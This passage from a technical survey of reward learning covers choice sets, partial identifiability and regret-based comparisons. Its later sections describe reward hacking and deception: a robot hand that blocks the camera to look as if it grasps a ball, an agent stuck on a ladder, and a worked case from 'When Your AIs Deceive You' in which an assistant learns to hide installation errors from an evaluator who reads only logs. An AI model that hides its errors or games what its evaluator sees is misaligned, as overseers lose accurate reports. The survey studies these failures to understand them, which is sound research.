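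When the owner has three sentences to choose from, the demonstration gives the true goal the highest probability, followed by the comparison and then the sentence. If the owner had exactly one sentence for each path, the options would be the same as in a demonstration, so the sentence would give the true goal the same probability as the demonstration and a higher one than the comparison.

The robot can also learn from what the owner could have said but didn't, which linguists call *pragmatic* interpretation. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that stood still would obey it, but a person who wanted that would have told the robot to stand still. The same reasoning applies to the rug. Once "stay put" is available, an owner with goal D would sometimes have used it, so "keep off the rug" becomes weaker evidence for D, and the probability of D falls from 0.43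 to 0.35.

But pragmatic reasoning can also mislead the robot. If the owner could have said "go round the rug to the door" but said "keep off the rug", the robot infers that the owner probably doesn't care about the door, and D rises to 0.47. If the owner does care about the door and just spoke carelessly, the availability of the more specific instruction makes the robot's inference less accurate.

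### When the robot has the wrong list

The robot can assume the wrong choice set for a demonstration or a sentence. Suppose a sofa blocked P2, the path round the rug, during the demonstration. To an owner with goal A, the three remaining paths are equally good, and the one demonstrated happens to cross the rug with clean wheels. A robot that knew about the sofa would give A a probability of 0.19 and C, the goal of an owner who likes the robot on the rug, 0.29. A robot that thought P2 was available would give A only 0.09, and C would become the most likely goal at 0.44.

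Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such mistakes systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack, and the robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Freedman and colleagues then simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds with lava and measured how much reward a robot lost by having the wrong list of options instead of the right one.

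The loss depended heavily on the kind of mistake. When the robot's list contained everything the person could do plus a better option that they couldn't, the loss averaged 0.23. When the list had that better option but left out some things the person could do, it averaged 2.06. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst item on the robot's list, and the robot concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava. Most mistakes did no harm, however, and the median loss was 0 for every kind. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards longer lists.

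Longer lists create a problem of their own, because the Boltzmann formula counts near-duplicates as separate options. Suppose the robot lists ten slightly different ways to cross the rug with clean wheels instead of one. After the same demonstration of P2, the probability of B falls from 0.27 to 0.12, even though nothing about the owner or the room has changed. An owner with goal B would now have ten good ways across, so the formula makes them less likely to go round. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* reports the same problem in language models' reward models, which can misrank responses when one category contains many near-copies. It describes an alternative formula that groups similar options, but then the designer has to decide which options are similar.

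### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function for a robot to maximise. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind. The paper calls the written function a *proxy reward* and assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in those environments.

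Suppose the owner writes "1 point for reaching the door" and tests it in a room without a rug, where the only alternative was "1 point for staying put". If the robot takes this reward literally, rugs don't matter, so it may cross one with muddy wheels. If it treats the reward as evidence, it learns only that the owner prefers reaching the door to staying put. Its beliefs become 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.16, just as they did after a +1 from an owner who expected it to stay put. These beliefs reflect that it has learned nothing about rugs, so it could ask, or go round to be safe.

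Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. Their robot considered many reward functions that would have worked equally well on the training maps, and chose the route whose worst-case reward was highest. When its sensors identified terrain directly, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the proxy reward literally often drove through it. Both robots had much more trouble avoiding lava when they relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. A drawback of the cautious robot is that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

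One of their approximations treats a written reward as a kind of demonstration. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as the designer's demonstration, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on it. On this reading, a written reward gives the robot roughly the same information as demonstrations in the same environment, so a designer who forgot about lava would leave it out of both.

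### The model assumes that feedback is about the world

Every reward function on the robot's list scores paths, and the grounding function turns each +1 or sentence into a path before the robot starts to learn. The list doesn't include "get the owner to press +1", so the calculation leaves out Cohen's proximal model, in which the goal is the signal itself.

Adding a feature for the number of +1s received wouldn't change much, because the robot would still be inferring what the owner wants. The formula would then describe an owner who wants the robot to receive +1s and gives feedback to make that happen.

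The designer has settled the message–referent ambiguity in advance, as in the design by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, here by writing down the choice set and the grounding. That works for a robot that computes its beliefs this way, but most current systems apply the model to only part of their training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually use the Boltzmann formula to fit the reward model to people's comparisons, but they then train the policy on the number that the reward model produces, and the formula does not determine what the policy takes that number to refer to.

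### Combining channels

Every channel produces the same kind of evidence, so a robot can combine channels by multiplying their probabilities. If the owner says "keep off the rug" and later gives a +1 to a robot they expected to stay put, the probability of A rises from 0.31 to 0.39 and that of D falls from 0.43 to 0.30. The score adds information about the door, which the sentence didn't mention.

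Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were better early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, similarly found that with a budget of five queries, demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than comparisons, corrections or emergency stops did, although the order changes when data is unlimited.

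Words and movements can also supply different information about a goal. *QuickLAP* (2025) notes that a push on a robot's arm often changes several features at once, and uses the person's words to work out which one they meant to change. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that language better conveys which features matter, while demonstrations better convey preferences over them.

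The person's choice of channel is evidence too. If they switch the robot off instead of pushing it onto another path, perhaps every path they could have pushed it onto led through lava. Jeon and colleagues found that a simulated robot that reasoned this way learned more from the same feedback. But it did badly when the person had picked the channel at random.

### Six channels in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared types of feedback on a larger scale in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten simulated environments, of which six required a body to walk, run or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved highway driving. For each type of feedback, they generated five datasets, typically of 10,000 items, trained a reward model on each, and then used that model to train an agent. The trajectory segments lasted up to 50 steps.

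No people took part. A program produced all the feedback from the true reward or from expert agents:

- **Ratings** sorted segments into ten bands according to their true return.
- **Comparisons** favoured whichever of two segments had the higher return, leaving out near-ties.
- **Demonstrations** came from the best of several expert agents.
- **Corrections** paired a segment with an expert's better attempt from the same starting point.
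- **Descriptions** grouped similar situations and actions together and gave each group its average true reward.
- **Descriptive preferences** compared two such groups.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did better in the swimming task. In three environments, agents trained on some of the feedback types matched the experts. In others, such as the swimming task and one with a four-legged body, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. When Metz and colleagues added noise, the reward models trained on descriptions lost the least accuracy, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more. With fewer items of feedback, comparisons still worked relatively well, but descriptions did noticeably worse.

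The "descriptions" contained no language, so this result does not show that words work better than ratings. Each description was a number attached to a precisely identified kind of situation, so the learner did not have to work out what the number referred to. A rating summed up as many as 50 steps in one of ten grades, whereas a description gave the average reward of a single step. The result suggests that a number is more useful when the learner knows exactly what it applies to.

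Metz and colleagues also had to decide which choice sets to use in their simulation. In the formula, the alternatives to a demonstration are all possible trajectories, which are too many to list. They used random behaviour as the alternative because it worked better than other imperfect behaviour. They did not account for what the rater expected when interpreting ratings, so a study with real people could produce a different ranking.

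They also checked how closely each learned reward function matched the true one. In the walking, running and swimming tasks, the reward functions learned from most types of feedback matched well, but those learned from demonstrations and corrections did not. Yet a close match was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. A simulated humanoid performed near expert level with reward functions that matched badly, while the four-legged body did poorly with ones that matched well. Feedback can apparently leave the reward function quite ambiguous and still be enough for the task. But each agent was trained and tested in the environment its feedback came from, so the tests were unlikely to reveal ambiguity that would matter only in other environments.

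Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type for a running two-legged cheetah, but did no better than a typical single type for a two-legged walker. Early trials suggested that two or three well-chosen types work better than all six together.

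## What unlimited demonstrations and comparisons reveal about a reward function

More data might have brought the learners in Metz and colleagues' simulations closer to the true reward function, but would not necessarily have let them identify it. If two reward functions lead a person to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions a learner still could not tell apart with unlimited data of a given kind.

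### Sorting reward functions into groups

A data source can be modeled as a function f that takes the true reward function R and returns everything a learner could find out from unlimited data. For demonstrations, f(R) is the demonstrator's policy. For comparisons, it is the person's pattern of choices between trajectories. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f gives the same result for both. With unlimited data, a learner can work out which group contains the true reward function, but not which function in that group it is.

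A source f is *no more ambiguous* than a source g if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A data source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if any reward functions that produce the same data under f also produce the same data under g. If the reverse doesn't hold, f is strictly less ambiguous. Some sources can't be ranked, because each distinguishes some reward functions that the other does not. Combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

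The same condition determines when leftover ambiguity is harmless. Let g now stand for whatever the learner will use the reward function for, such as finding the best policy. If the condition holds, every reward function in the group leads to the same best policy.

### Potential shaping in a corridor

Suppose a robot can be in the hall, the doorway or the living room. At each step it can go forward or wait, and once it reaches the living room it stays there. The owner wants it in the living room, so reward function A gives 1 point for every step it spends there. With a discount of γ = 0.9, starting in the living room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, starting in the doorway is worth at most 9, and starting in the hall at most 8.1.

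*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials can be any numbers, except that a state that ends the task must have a potential of 0. Suppose they are 8.1 for the hall, 9 for the doorway and 10 for the living room. Waiting in the hall then earns 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. The same calculation for the other steps gives reward function B:

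| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | −0.81 |
| Doorway to living room | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in the doorway | 0 | −0.9 |
| Stay in the living room | 1 | 0 |

An owner with reward function B gets nothing from having the robot in the living room and dislikes waiting in the other two places, but the best behaviour is the same as under A. Starting from the hall, going straight to the living room earns 8.1 under A and 0 under B. Waiting one step first earns 7.29 under A and −0.81 under B, and waiting forever earns 0 under A and −8.1 under B. B always gives 8.1 less because the potential the robot gains on entering a state cancels out when it leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains.

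Even a demonstrator's mistakes would look the same under both reward functions. In the hall, going forward is better than waiting by 0.81 under each function, so a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 2 would go forward 83% of the time in either case.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that a learner can identify rewards for state–action pairs only up to this kind of shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions. An extra assumption can reduce the ambiguity. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on where the robot is, it can rule out B, which gives different rewards for going forward and waiting in the hall. By the lecture note's test, only a constant added to the reward in all three places would then be undetermined in this corridor.

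### What each source leaves undetermined

Three other kinds of change matter for the comparison:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average. Suppose the floor is slippery, and going forward gets the robot through the doorway 80% of the time. Rewards of 10 for getting through and 0 for slipping average 8, but so do rewards of 5 for getting through and 20 for slipping.
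- *Masking* changes rewards only for steps outside the data. A step may be impossible under the environment's rules, or possible but unreachable from any starting state.

The table lists what Skalse and colleagues proved for each source in a fixed environment. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is more likely to choose an action the better it is in the long run. A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. A fragment is any part of a trajectory, however short.

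| What the learner sees | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| A maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least scaling and masking of impossible steps; at most masking of impossible steps and any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
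| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least scaling, masking of unreachable steps, and shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible steps |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of complete trajectories | Masking of unreachable steps, and shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| The total reward of every fragment | Masking of impossible steps |
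| The total reward of every complete trajectory | Masking of unreachable steps, and shaping with a potential of 0 in all starting states |

The first three rows assume that the learner knows the whole policy. A learner that has only recordings also learns nothing about unreachable steps, and if the demonstrator is optimal, it learns very little about places the demonstrator never goes.

Noisy comparisons leave the reward less ambiguous than perfect ones do, because the Boltzmann formula links how often a person picks an option to how much better it is. Suppose β = 2 and the owner picks a single step over no step 88% of the time. The reward for that step must then be ½ log(0.88 / 0.12), or about 1. An owner who never made mistakes would pick the step every time, and the learner would know only that its reward was positive.

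This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on the learner seeing each pair many times. The learner must also know β to determine the scale of the rewards.

When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and is better than the safe action. If a win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and is worse. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes rank winning first, the safe result second and losing last in both cases, so the learner would need to know whether the person prefers the gamble to the safe action.

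### Why observed reward can be less ambiguous than demonstrations

A learner that sees the reward on every step knows the reward function wherever it has been. In the corridor, it can distinguish A from B the first time it waits in the hall, because it receives either 0 or −0.81. Unlimited demonstrations would never reveal the difference. By this measure, scalar reward can be strictly less ambiguous than expert demonstrations.

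With unlimited data, demonstrations are therefore not always clearer than reward, contrary to the common intuition. But the learner needs a separate reward number for every step, because some ambiguity from potential shaping remains if the owner scores only complete runs. The learner also has to visit the relevant situations. CoinRun's agent never saw a coin away from the right-hand end in training, so its data couldn't show the reward for reaching one elsewhere.

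Assuming unlimited data also ignores the effort of collecting each piece of feedback. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations can reveal more than comparisons when the learner gets only a few of either. Much of the ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues found that demonstrations from any of the three kinds of demonstrator are enough for this, as are scores and noisy comparisons, but noiseless comparisons of fragments are not always enough.

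None of this answers the magic-box argument, because the theorems assume that the function generating the numbers a learner receives is the one its designers intended. Cohen disputes that assumption. Complete data about those numbers would only confirm the proximal model, in which the reward is whatever the camera records.

### Moving to a new environment

Differences between reward functions that are harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose a learner has settled on reward function B but recorded it as rewards for commands, with 0 for "forward" and −0.81 for "wait" in the hall. The owner then installs a faulty controller that swaps the two commands. A robot following A would use "wait" to get to the living room, but one following B would choose "forward" forever and stay in the hall.

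If the learner had instead assigned the −0.81 to staying in the hall, whatever the command, B would still work. Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment as long as the potentials apply to the states the robot actually enters. But the learner never saw "wait" move the robot from the hall to the doorway, so it could give that step any reward and still fit the data.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for every source that leaves redistribution undetermined, including all the demonstrations in the table. If an action's outcome probabilities change in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward. For example, if going forward on the slippery floor now works only half the time, rewards of 10 and 0 average 5, while rewards of 5 and 20 average 12.5, although both pairs averaged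 8 before. A learner that had already seen the reward for each outcome would know the right average. The result holds only if rewards can vary with an action's outcome. If they can't, redistribution is impossible, though some potential shaping usually remains.

Demonstrations in several environments can help resolve the ambiguity. With the swapped commands, an expert would use "wait" in the hall, and the learner would find that its command-based version of B was wrong. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough. They ask which environments a learner should choose when demonstrations are expensive. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's mass or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

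Their method first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a reasonable estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, with a known amount of randomness. If the expert falls short of that, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

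### What people compare when they compare two attempts

The results for comparisons depend on why a person prefers one attempt. The usual model assumes that people add up the reward within each segment they see. Knox and colleagues call this sum the *partial return* and argue that people are more likely to judge by *regret*, which measures how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment σ is

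regret(σ) = V(start) − (reward within σ + V(end))

where V is the most reward a robot could still earn from a given state.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, without discounting, and it starts four steps away. In the first segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so someone judging by partial return would have no preference. The regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 for the first and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 for the second, so someone judging by regret would prefer the first.

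Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the robot gain 1 point per step instead of losing 1. The partial return of both segments rises by 4, so a person judging by partial return would make the same choices as before. But the best behaviour changes from reaching the goal to never reaching it, because reaching it ends the task. A learner that assumes people judge by partial return can't determine from these choices which of the two rewards is right.

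This seems to conflict with the table, where noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible step, because the two papers allow different comparisons. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including between a single step and no step. Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length, so a constant added to every step's reward cancels out. Researchers usually collect comparisons of equal length, so Knox and colleagues' result is more relevant in practice.

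Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare segments of behavior by regret, unlimited comparisons always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, whether or not the comparisons are noisy. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so a learner that has seen all the comparisons can work out which actions are optimal in every state.

They also collected comparisons from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who judged a delivery agent moving around a grid. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned using regret produced better policies. However, people can judge by regret only if they recognise good behaviour, and they may not if they see only part of what happened.

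### Means and ends

A person may also like a segment because it ends somewhere promising. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice could mean that she likes vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or that she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

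The standard method can recover the wrong reward function. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each step by the future reward they expect from where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that a learner that assumes the usual partial-return model will then recover the value of each state, up to a constant, instead of its reward. It will therefore treat every state that is useful for reaching reward as rewarding in itself.

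They use an example with three states to show how harmful this can be. The first has a reward of 0, the second −1 and the third a large number, say 20. The agent can leave the first state only with a small probability at each step, say 1 in 15. It must then pass through the second state to reach the third, which sends it back to the first. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.12 per step.

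Suppose the learner mistakenly gives the second state a reward of 2 because it leads to the third. Staying there forever appears to earn 2 per step, while going round the cycle appears to earn 22/17, or about 1.29. The agent therefore stays in the second state and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, a 13% share for value is enough to cause this in the example. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share is enough if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

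Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it doesn't cause this failure. It subtracts the current state's potential at each step, whether the agent leaves or stays, so the agent can't collect the same potential repeatedly. A learner that mistakes value for reward rewards the agent again for every step it spends in a promising state.

The confusion could be less harmful if the owner judged by regret. Reward function B is exactly the negative of each step's regret, and it leads to the right behaviour. However, Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in earlier experiments when they learned only an approximation of such a function.

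Marklund and colleagues cite a real example from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, presumably because climbing leads towards the key. Staying on the ladder let the game continue, whereas getting the key and finishing the level would have ended it.

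### Goals and mistakes

The results so far all assume some rule that links what people want to what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without such a rule. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

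Suppose the owner leaves a mug on the windowsill when the phone rings. They may want a tidy room but be forgetful, or they may want the mug there and be perfectly rational. Or they may want the room as untidy as possible but plan so badly that they nearly always do the opposite of what they want. These three combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it all predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always behaves in the observed way. Watching a person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a suitable planner can produce the new behaviour too. A learner in this position is no better off than the robot with an arbitrarily corrupted reward sensor studied by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, and faces the same limit on worst-case regret.

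An obvious reply is that the learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly any more complex than that:

- The person has no preferences and acts this way regardless.
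- The person gets 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the absurd pairs.

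This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and the paper offers only informal arguments for its conjecture that sensible explanations are complex. Simplicity also has a problem that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward function in the sensible pair and the planner's response to it produces a new pair that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but in which the person has the opposite preferences.

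Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that these can't come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The same problem applies to words and scores. Saying "I forgot the mug" is also behaviour, and someone who wanted an untidy room but always misreported their goals could say it too. The sentence is very informative once the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann warn against taking people's accounts of their own mistakes at face value, because those accounts can change with the framing of the question.

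Assuming a particular planner, such as the Boltzmann formula, avoids the impossibility result but introduces its own errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model will ever fully capture how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. For example, most methods assume people are risk-neutral, although they often aren't. The practical question is how wrong a model can be before the learner infers the wrong goal.

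### Planning for every reward that fits

Most algorithms pick one reward function that fits the data and act as if it were true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that the chosen function may be a constant, which fits any demonstration because it rates all behaviour as equally good. The paper suggests choosing a reward function that separates the demonstrators as clearly as possible from a policy known to be much worse.

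Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all the reward functions that fit, which they call the *feasible set*. They criticise the framework of Skalse and colleagues for classifying ambiguity as either harmless or harmful without measuring how much harm it could do. Their alternative is to choose the answer x whose worst-case loss is smallest:

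minimise over x: max L(r, x), for r in the feasible set

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. The minimum also tells the user how bad the result could be. If it is too high, they need more feedback. The lava-avoiding robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already planned for the worst case in a similar way, but Lazzati and Metelli apply the idea to many kinds of feedback and many uses of a reward function.

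In a small experiment, Alice likes balls, squares and triangles on a road to different degrees, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner answers with the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. If it had picked a reward function from the set arbitrarily, it could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

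The feedback didn't establish which way of steering Alice prefers, and a cautious method can't determine that either. But the learner can measure its own uncertainty. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, mainly handles questions of this kind, about how much better one policy is than another, and they leave most other uses to future work.

Their framework can also include statements, provided someone translates them into constraints on the reward function. One of their examples is that a certain action is worth 80% of a whole trajectory. Such a statement could rule out many reward functions that fit every demonstration.

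The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set. For demonstrations, Rob-ReL needs a limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. If the limit is too strict, the set may exclude the true reward function. Without a limit, the demonstrations rule out no reward functions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

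## Comparisons made by people who see only part of what happened

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to choose between two short clips at a time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to block the camera's view of it, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

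An evaluator who preferred such a clip honestly reported which attempt she believed had succeeded, but her choices fit the goal "look from this camera as if you are holding the ball" better than the goal "hold the ball". The rewards in CoinRun fit both of its possible goals equally well. Here, a learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything gets evidence for the wrong goal, and more comparisons from the same camera make it more confident in that goal.

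### Choices based on beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add the evaluator's beliefs to the usual model of comparisons. The agent goes through a sequence of states s, which it sees in full. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video or a log, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence that might have produced it. She values what she sees at the return she expects under those beliefs:

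V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

where G(s) is the true return of a sequence. Her choices between two observations then follow the Boltzmann formula, with V in place of the true return. Her belief serves as the grounding function, because it translates a video into what she thinks happened.

The standard method leaves out the belief and treats her choices as if she had seen the whole sequence. If each state always produces the same observation, a learner with unlimited comparisons then recovers V instead of G, up to a constant. Training on V produces the behaviour that looks best to her. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

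### An assistant that hides its errors

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package for running computations on graphics cards) normally, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. The evaluator reads only the log, where a successful installation appears with either command.

The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, and a 50% chance that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. She therefore values this log at −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, so a hidden failure looks 2 points better to her than a visible one,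 although it is actually 1 point worse.

The table shows the average return of each option in this case and in a second case, where CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return, 50% case | Apparent return, 50% case | True return, 10% case | Apparent return, 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
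| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the standard method trains the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which they define as behaviour that looks better to the evaluator than the best policy's behaviour does and makes her overestimate the return by more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

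In the 10% case, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator is so suspicious of silent logs that the standard method favours trying to install CUDA and logging the likely failure. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant accepts a lower true return so that the evaluator underestimates that return less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

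They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, these are the only ways to go wrong. If the standard method prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

The chosen policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the chosen policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less.

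Making the evaluator more suspicious helps only in some cases. In the 50% case, the assistant logs its errors if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. But if CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing, the standard method never chooses to stop, however suspicious the evaluator is. This is because stopping always produces the silent log, whereas hiding errors produces it only when the installation fails.

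An ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy she was judging wouldn't have this problem, because her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. For example, she would know that a silent log from an assistant that always hides errors means the installation failed. Real evaluators don't know the assistant's exact policy, and it changes during training.

### What a learner can infer if it knows her beliefs

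Suppose the learner knows B exactly. It can then treat the evaluator's choices as evidence about what she believed had happened. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, the return functions that fit are exactly those of the form

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes, and it must be possible to produce it by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards. The functions that meet both conditions form a linear subspace, which Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant, just as they do when the evaluator sees everything, and the learner can find the best policy.

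The ambiguity is larger in the CUDA example. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that discards errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices show only that their rewards average 10. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but her choices would also fit rewards of −90 without the command and 110 with it. A learner that inferred the second pair would always hide errors.

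That loses only half a point on average here, because the evaluator minds a hidden failure 1 point more than a visible one. If she minded it 100 points more, the average loss would be 50 points, and the learner could still find a reward for the command large enough to outweigh the penalty. Unlike potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, this kind of ambiguity can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

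In a similar example, the ambiguity disappears. The assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log shows a failure but normally doesn't show a success, so if it mentions only Python, either NumPy installed successfully or the assistant never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the evaluator is 90% confident that NumPy was installed when the log doesn't mention it, the standard method trains the assistant to skip NumPy. If she is only 10% confident, it trains the assistant to print a long log that she doesn't want to read.

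A learner that knows her confidence can work out the right returns:

1. She can see every failure. By comparing an immediate failure with doing nothing, the learner finds that a failure costs 1 point.
2. It adds that point to the value of "Python installed, NumPy failed" to get the value of stopping after Python.
3. At 90% confidence, she values the silent log 4.5 points above stopping. NumPy must therefore be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points.

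Lang and colleagues tested this on a simulated evaluator in four settings, two for each example. The standard method failed in all four. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three but still hid errors in the 50% CUDA case. They attributed its success in the 10% case, where ambiguity remained, to luck.

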